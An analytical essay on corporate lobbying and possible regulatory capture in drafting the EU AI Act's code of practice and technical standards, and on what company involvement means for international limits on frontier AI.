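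According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and communications and also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. If 300 organisations each send ten pages, few experts will read all 3,000, so whoever writes the summary can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. The investigation found no example of this. Publishing the summaries alongside the original comments would have let participants check for omissions.

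Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that in May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The two groups argued that the Commission should have rejected consultancies with a commercial interest in the rules. The Ombudsman had given a similar warning about policy contracts in 2020. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three AI inquiries under way in 2026, none of which concerns the consultants.

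### How two safeguards changed

The first draft included provisions on large-scale illegal discrimination and on the evaluation of models by outsiders. Companies objected to both, but the two provisions had different outcomes.

| Text | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Evaluation by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk | Independent experts assess risks, with much of the detail left open |
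| Second draft, December 2024 | Still listed as a systemic risk | Outside risk assessment becomes a firmer requirement |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to a list of other risks "for potential consideration" | Outside risk assessment before release, unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four named risks, but providers must look for systemic risks to fundamental rights | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |

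A general-purpose model can spread discrimination widely because many other products depend on it. If 5,000 employers used recruitment software built on the same model, and the model gave slightly lower scores to applicants with foreign names, each employer might see too few applications to notice. The model's provider would be better placed to find the problem and could fix it for all of them at once.

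After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each sent a paper to EU member states asking for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both papers, found that the companies had worded the request identically. The third draft made this change, requiring a provider to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

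The final code partly reversed an earlier weakening of the rules on risk assessment. Every provider covered by the safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any that it finds. This is stronger than a list of risks for "potential consideration" because the search is compulsory. But if a provider concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, it doesn't have to assess it further under that chapter.

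*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the second draft's compulsory third-party assessments contradicted the Act, could expose trade secrets and would create bottlenecks. It preferred "independent testing" but did not say who would do it. The final code still requires qualified outside evaluators to test the most advanced models. A provider can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

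The final requirement for outside evaluation is somewhat narrower than the third draft's, which covered the risks as a whole and not only tests of the model. An evaluator who only tests the model might find that it can help with a cyberattack, but not be asked whether the provider's safeguards and estimate of the remaining risk are adequate. The provider also chooses the evaluators. Still, companies that wanted to remove compulsory outside evaluation did not succeed.

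The industry fought harder over copyright. One person at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The earlier drafts had required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that providers obtained from others. In the third draft this became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code dropped it. The lobbying paper in the German register had asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The shared phrase may reflect lobbying, but it is common in legal writing, so it is weaker evidence than the identical sentences on discrimination.

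Rights-holders were also divided. The final code requires web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rights-holders considered this inadequate but could not agree on an alternative. The drafters might have chosen robots.txt even without pressure from AI companies, because it was the one method websites already used widely.

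### What caused the changes

The evidence on discrimination meets much of the stricter test of capture, because two companies asked for a specific change that weakened the rule, and the next draft included it. Some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act also thought the drafts departed from it. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that a group of them, including Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern".

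But the published record does not show why the chairs made the change. Companies make many requests, so some will match later drafts by chance or because the requests were reasonable. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from the same source, but not that the chairs would have left discrimination where it was without their requests.

Another explanation is the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Less capable models can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably doesn't fit the definition. The phrases that van der Geest criticised in the third draft come from this definition. The Act also has separate rules for companies that build AI systems used in areas such as recruitment.

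However, the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. The drafters could therefore have kept discrimination on the compulsory list without going beyond the Act. The Act also left them a choice on outside evaluation. Its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so they had legal grounds to make outside evaluation optional, but they did not do so.

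The dates make it harder to tell whether pressure from the US government influenced the code. In late April, the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US mission to the EU criticising the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in carrying out the Act. The third draft had appeared in March, so the letter probably came too late to influence it, though it could have affected the final text. In February, Vice President JD Vance had already warned at the Paris AI summit that regulation could kill the technology, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

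The Commission had its own reasons for wanting a lighter code. Its priorities had shifted towards competitiveness since the Act was negotiated, and in February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs were independent, but the Commission had to approve their work, so they could see without being instructed that a demanding text might fail.

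The Commission's turn towards deregulation is difficult to separate from lobbying. Virkkunen made the promise about a week after Meta and Google had criticised the code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen parts of the AI Act and EU data protection law. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the package's proposals with what the companies had lobbied for. Lobbying may have helped persuade the Commission that rules were holding Europe back, but slow growth and worries about falling behind the United States and China could also have persuaded it.

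Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that the Digital Omnibus continues an approach the EU adopted much earlier. They compared the code with the AI Act and with ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019. The guidelines covered social and environmental well-being, whereas the code concentrates on documents, tests and the technical management of risk. Signatories define their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that companies now help produce the regulation they are subject to, and warn of capture.

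Their close reading shows which ideas the three documents share, but it can't show who put them there. A tool for complying with specific legal duties also naturally covers less than a set of ethical principles. Their account is closest to cultural capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the industry does, and it has the same weakness. Officials may treat AI risk as a technical matter because companies taught them to, or because many of the risks are technical.

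This is moderate evidence of weak capture on discrimination, although the Commission's own agenda is a serious rival explanation. There is less evidence of capture in the safety chapter as a whole, where the drafters kept external evaluation despite the companies' objections.

### Why signatures gave companies bargaining power

A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act. The tobacco guidelines tell governments to refuse voluntary agreements that companies offer in place of binding law, but the code doesn't replace the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and may have to answer more questions from the European Commission. The Commission said it would concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code.

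That choice limits how strict the code can be. Suppose following a strict code would cost a company €30 million a year and proving compliance another way would cost €20 million. If the company cares only about money, it will refuse to sign until the drafters cut the cost of the code to €20 million. The Commission can raise this limit by making the alternative less attractive, for example by examining non-signatories more closely. If that increases the cost of the alternative to €35 million, the company will sign the strict code.

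While companies were negotiating over the code in 2025, refusing to sign it carried little immediate risk because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. The rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict sales in the EU and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

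Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the large companies stayed out, and that officials would therefore concede enough to get them to sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the Commission made the problem worse by treating signatures as the measure of success. Writing shortly before the final text appeared, they said the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Theirs is an opinion article, though Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until 2025. They also point out that the Commission could instead adopt the code through an implementing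 act, which would give it general validity across the EU whether or not companies had signed. A committee of member-state experts could still block this by a qualified majority.

If the Commission had imposed the code, companies that objected might have challenged it in court, and the dispute could have left everyone uncertain about the rules for years. The Commission would also have been imposing a text presented to companies as voluntary. But it could have kept the option open during the negotiations, which would have made a refusal to sign less threatening.

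### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, gives a total of 29. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission's list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other large Chinese developer.

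Meta's refusal did not stop its main American competitors from signing. The drafters may therefore have had more room to resist industry pressure than they thought, since a company gains little from staying out if its rivals have an easier relationship with the regulator. But the concessions in the third draft and the final text may have persuaded those rivals to sign. Some industry representatives still complained that the final code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of a fair balance, because each side has reason to complain whatever the result.

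### A gap between the code and the Act

The AI Act requires providers to record how much energy their models consume. The code includes a form for this, but according to the Green Software Foundation, it lets providers leave out the figure if they lack critical information from the company that supplies their computers or hardware. However, the Act already lets providers that don't know the consumption base the figure on the computing resources they used, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. This covers small developers that rent computing power and may well not know how much electricity they have used.

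Suppose a developer trained a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip, with its cooling, drew about 1 kilowatt. Running 24 hours a day, they would have used roughly 720,000 kilowatt-hours. The estimate might be off by a fifth, but it would be far more useful to a regulator than a blank entry.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman about the exemption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend individual provisions. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position, and how it would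 decide whether to give the code general validity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

The Commission's answer matters beyond energy because, if it can only accept or reject the whole code, a weak provision will survive as long as the other measures are good enough. Few officials would reject 40 measures to correct one. Companies would then have good reason to focus their lobbying on a few details late in the drafting. The exemption also moved the text in a direction some of the industry wanted, since the lobbying paper in the German register had called the second draft's demand for energy data disproportionate. That match alone is not enough to show that lobbying produced the exemption.

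### The signatory taskforce

Companies stayed involved after the code's text was final. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that its work includes guidance, technical developments and research. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, it discussed measures on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

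Many of the code's provisions depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", whose meaning will become clear only in practice. If the taskforce agrees that two weeks is enough time for an outside evaluator to test a model, that understanding could matter as much as anything in the drafts. Regulators routinely discuss new rules with the companies that have to follow them, and inconsistent interpretations would help nobody. But the hundreds of organisations that commented on the drafts are not members of the taskforce. They could still check its interpretations if the AI Office published each one it accepted, with its reasons.

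The code is also meant to be temporary. A different set of committees will write harmonised standards, which will eventually supplement the code and give companies a presumption of conformity.

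## Who writes the technical standards for AI

The first standards for the AI Act cover different products from the code of practice, so they will not replace it. The code is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, while the standards are for companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and the courts. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer can follow the code while the software company follows the standards.

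JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The two bodies set it up in June 2021. The European Commission sent them a request for the standards in May 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. The standards cover risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as how a company manages quality and checks that its system complies with the law.

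Some of these subjects involve judgments about acceptable risk as well as engineering. The Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't define how much risk that is. Suppose a recruitment tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of equally qualified women for interview, so that the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. The tool would pass a standard that required a ratio of at least 0.8 and fail one that required at least 0.9. The people who choose the measurement therefore also decide how much protection the law gives, as with the ISO cigarette test.

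A standard might avoid the question by requiring the company only to test for a gap, record it and take steps to reduce it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* that standards tend to focus more on process than on results, which makes results harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still cause the harm.

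### How JTC 21 reaches a decision

Members of JTC 21's five working groups draft the standards. They speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and try to reach a consensus. Above them, national delegations make strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation presents a position that a "mirror committee" at its national standards body has agreed in advance. A company can therefore influence a text both when its employee helps draft it and when a mirror committee decides how the country should vote.

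CEN and CENELEC put each finished draft out for public comment through their national members. Normally the members then hold a formal vote before the standard is final. In October 2025 the two bodies decided they could publish the delayed AI standards directly after a positive vote at the comment stage, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. This saves time but gives delegations one fewer chance to object to the final wording.

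Seven Commission officials observe the committee but do not vote or draft. They explain what the Act requires and warn the drafters about text the Commission would probably reject.

Four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses have a legal right to take part, but no vote. The EU pays for much of their work. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants are €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These grants total about €4.2 million and cover standards of every kind, of which AI is a small part. The Commission also funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme and has given grants to recruit experts from universities, small companies and civil society.

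Of these four organisations, Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on making the process more inclusive. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. The Commission acknowledges that the four still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and one expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

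### The international committee behind it

JTC 21 builds partly on international standards. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to international standards that meet European needs. A progress chart from JTC 21 showed that more than a third of its planned standards closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. The chart also listed an editor for each of seven of those international texts. Six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM.

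When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who had worked in both SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, said large technology companies were much more dominant in SC 42. The consumer and trade union bodies that have a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and would need roughly twice the staff to follow both. An organisation with staff for only the European meetings may therefore join the discussion after the main ideas have been developed.

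Governments, as well as companies, try to shape these texts. China's market regulator said in November 2026 that it had organised leading companies and research institutes to lead work on 29 basic international AI standards (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). A Chinese official added that EU bodies had adopted one of the standards, on data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. When a government organises companies in this way, it is hard to tell whose interests a proposal serves.

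### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 (16 percent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, some of which had several. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

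The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name. They added others whom colleagues had mentioned in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to assume that some kinds of members were more likely than others to advertise their role, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains customers by mentioning the committee, while a civil servant gains very little. Some companies may also prefer their engineers to keep quiet about it.

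The Commission said at the time that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, then 57 were missing from it. The industry share would be 39 percent if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 percent if all of them did. The count is good evidence of a large industry presence, but it does not prove that industry had a majority.

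Official figures don't establish whether most of the experts come from industry. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ. A self-employed consultant, for example, could be an "independent" in the questionnaire and a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The full results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many members had replied.

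Some national standards bodies publish membership lists, which are firmer evidence. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee on AI and more than half the members of the French and British committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. But even an accurate list is a poor guide to who does the work. An officer active in one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the standards and that at most five wrote them.

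### One company in several delegations

A company with offices in several EU countries can pay to join the standards body in each of them and ask to join each national delegation. A small German company usually has access only to the German committee. Where a large company has no office, it can hire a consultant, who does not have to publicly name the client.

In meetings, participants hear only an expert's name and country. One person with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues from the same company. In a group that works by consensus, this can make one company's opinion look like broad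 international agreement.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Under the rules, a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed. But the head usually takes an active part in the discussion that produces this position, and can choose how firmly to defend it.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to take part through subsidiaries. A subsidiary in France employs people there and will have to follow the standard, and a national committee may welcome any member with time to read the drafts. Much of the testimony is also anonymous. However, the European Commission has confirmed that JTC 21's online platform records which national body appointed an expert, but no other affiliation. The mobile standards body 3GPP limits how many votes one corporate group can cast. JTC 21 could not apply a similar limit to its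 experts without first recording who employs them.

### Why the Commission defends the arrangement

The European Commission called the industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Companies know how AI systems work and will be the main users of the standards. The Commission also said that clearly more experts from civil society, especially in law and fundamental rights, were involved than in work on other product safety laws. That may well be true, but the comparison shows little, because earlier standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. Two academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory have pointed out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

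The strongest part of the defence is that the Commission reviews each JTC 21 standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The Commission hired the consultancy EY to assess draft standards for some earlier laws, but said that EY, which has clients in the industry and people in JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards. It relies on its own staff for those and says they have the necessary expertise. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They checked, for example, whether the wording left room for arbitrary choices and whether another laboratory could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

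Such a review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act. It is less useful where the Act leaves a choice open, as it does with "acceptable" risk, because several answers may satisfy the law and the reviewers will see only the one the committee chose.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry and two court rulings

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September and put 13 questions to the Commission in a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

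Much of the dispute depended on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In one of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish case about crushed stone for a building, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. One reason was that the Commission supervises the process, and Anjinho quoted the Court's reference to "detailed monitoring". In January 2025 the Commission had said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

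In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety, which standards bodies sell. The Court held that disclosing them served an overriding public interest, because people should have free access to the law. It did not have to decide whether the public can also see how a committee arrived at the text.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. But it argued that *Public.Resource.Org* did not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and it refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee.

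The commercial argument for secrecy is reasonable for a nearly finished draft, because publishing it might reduce sales of the final standard. It is much weaker for a list of the experts' employers, which is unlikely to affect sales. The Commission had earlier cited data protection as a reason for keeping the list of participants private, but CEN and CENELEC could ask experts to agree to publication when they join, or publish only the number of experts from each company.

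Anjinho wrote again on 30 April. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she praised the Commission's cooperation but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or participant lists. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

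The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their standards meaningfully, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more transparent, and made several suggestions. The inquiry was not set up to determine whether companies had too much influence over a particular standard.

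### Where the standards stand

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. The standard sets out how a provider should run a quality management system, the procedures and records it uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited the standard in October and that it took effect on the 14th. Companies can buy the standard as a PDF, and the Commission also has to disclose it under *Public.Resource.Org* now that it is part of EU law.

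Most providers will not need it for some time. The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 legislators postponed those duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, as 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

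In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation on how Europe makes standards in general, which would replace the one from 2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposals would speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation. These aims may conflict, because a shorter timetable is hardest on organisations with only one person to read every draft.

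### Has company participation weakened a draft?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that company participation weakened a specific JTC 21 standard. The best-documented attempt concerns the standard that became EN 18286.

ISO and the IEC had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to use the international text. That would have been much cheaper for a company already following it than adopting a second system.

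The main problem was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people a year. Few of them find out, so the bank expects to pay only €50,000 in compensation, while correcting the system would cost €200,000. A manager who considers only the risk to the bank might leave the system alone. Under the Act, the harm to all 1,000 people matters, even if they never complain.

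JTC 21 did not adopt the international standard. Its experts went through the text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and departed from the rest. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. A representative of small businesses led the working group responsible, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning. On the stricter test of capture, industry pressed for a text that fell short of the law but did not get it. It isn't clear that the companies meant to weaken the Act. Experts had drafted ISO/IEC 42001 before legislators adopted the Act, and the expert who criticised the standard's definition of risk said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

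The companies may still have gained time. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some of the people it interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays. The postponement of the Act's duties gave providers of stand-alone systems another 16 months to comply. But no published evidence shows that anyone prolonged the dispute to gain time, and standards that deal with fundamental rights for the first time would probably have been slow to write anyway. Late standards also hurt companies that want to know what the law requires, particularly small ones.

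The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. To prove one, a researcher would need the successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change and that person's employer. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents within the committees. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both final, so anyone can compare them, but that would show only which passages the drafters kept, not who argued for keeping them.

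## Whether AI companies' role in drafting rules threatens international restraint

The EU's code and standards apply in one market. A larger worry is that companies, by helping to write texts like these, will weaken whatever limits governments later agree on internationally. The argument has five premises:

1. Binding international limits would cost frontier AI companies more than they would gain.
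2. Rule-makers depend on these companies for information and for access to their models.
3. When companies help to draft a text, it moves their way.
4. Texts drafted like this become the model for international agreements.
5. Governments will not correct the result.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all of them were true. The premises are not independent, because a company that expects to lose from a limit will try harder to shape it. But most of them are true only of some companies and some limits.

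### What limits would cost the companies

Some AI companies say they want limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. He proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for the other companies. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call.

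In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments and audits and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

A company can support a common limit out of self-interest. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion in its first three months, and its developer delays it by three months. That revenue arrives late. If the developer delays alone, it may also lose $15 billion from customers who switch permanently to a rival. When a common limit delays every developer, customers have no newer model to switch to. DuPont preferred an international limit on CFCs to a purely American one for much the same reason.

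Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and by September it wanted governments to slow all AI developers down. But a company that found its promise too burdensome might also drop it and support a law that may never pass. One way to tell the difference is to look at what the company gives up while there is no law.

So far Anthropic has given up fairly little. It delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), by at least six weeks according to its CEO, Dario Amodei. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Letting in outside evaluators may be a more serious concession, because they could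 find things the company would rather not publish.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably agree on little else. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The accusation still has some force, because a company that profits from being ahead has a reason to favour limits that keep it ahead.

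Amodei's description of the limits supports this reading. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. He also wants to keep export controls on China, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A halt would cost AI companies far more than a short delay. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices presumably expect much more capable models. A delay of a few months would hardly change that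 expectation, but an indefinite ban on more capable models would undo much of it.

### Where the political money goes

The AI industry's political spending supports candidates with differing views on regulation. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

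Lobbying budgets are smaller and harder to interpret. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the US federal government, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic, but Meta's figure covers issues from children's safety to taxes.

This money mostly concerns American elections and laws, so it is only indirect evidence about international limits. It could still affect them, because the US Senate can approve a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 opponents could block one in a full Senate. Spending also doesn't guarantee results. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

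The premise about cost is therefore probably true of strict limits, such as an indefinite halt, and probably false of mild limits that also bind competitors. Companies are thus less likely to oppose any agreement outright than the argument assumes. They may instead help governments reach an agreement and steer them towards its mildest version.

### Who holds the information

AI companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write limits on AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford University index. Around 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go to work in industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

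Governments have built up some expertise of their own. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The institute described how far this would go as "highly uncertain". Burnham read the letter to MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

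The missing information would matter if governments tried to limit AI self-improvement. Suppose they agree that AI may do no more than half of a company's research. If AI writes 90 percent of the company's code but makes only 20 percent of the decisions about which experiments to run, the company exceeds the limit on the first measure and complies on the second. Outsiders cannot calculate either figure without the company's records, and they may not know which measure better reflects the danger. If the drafters ask the company which one to use, it has a reason to suggest counting decisions, because that would put it within the limit.

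However, governments can demand information from companies without letting them help draft the rules. The tobacco guidelines recommend this, and the EU's AI Office can already do it. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom financial regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to an authority with legal powers, while a company that voluntarily invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and make them report to the regulator.

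That solution works best for the few governments with frontier AI companies or large markets. A small country that joins a treaty can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California or Beijing, so it would have to rely on the host government or on an international body with powers that don't yet exist. For most states, then, the dependence will last longer.

### A pact drafted by a chief executive

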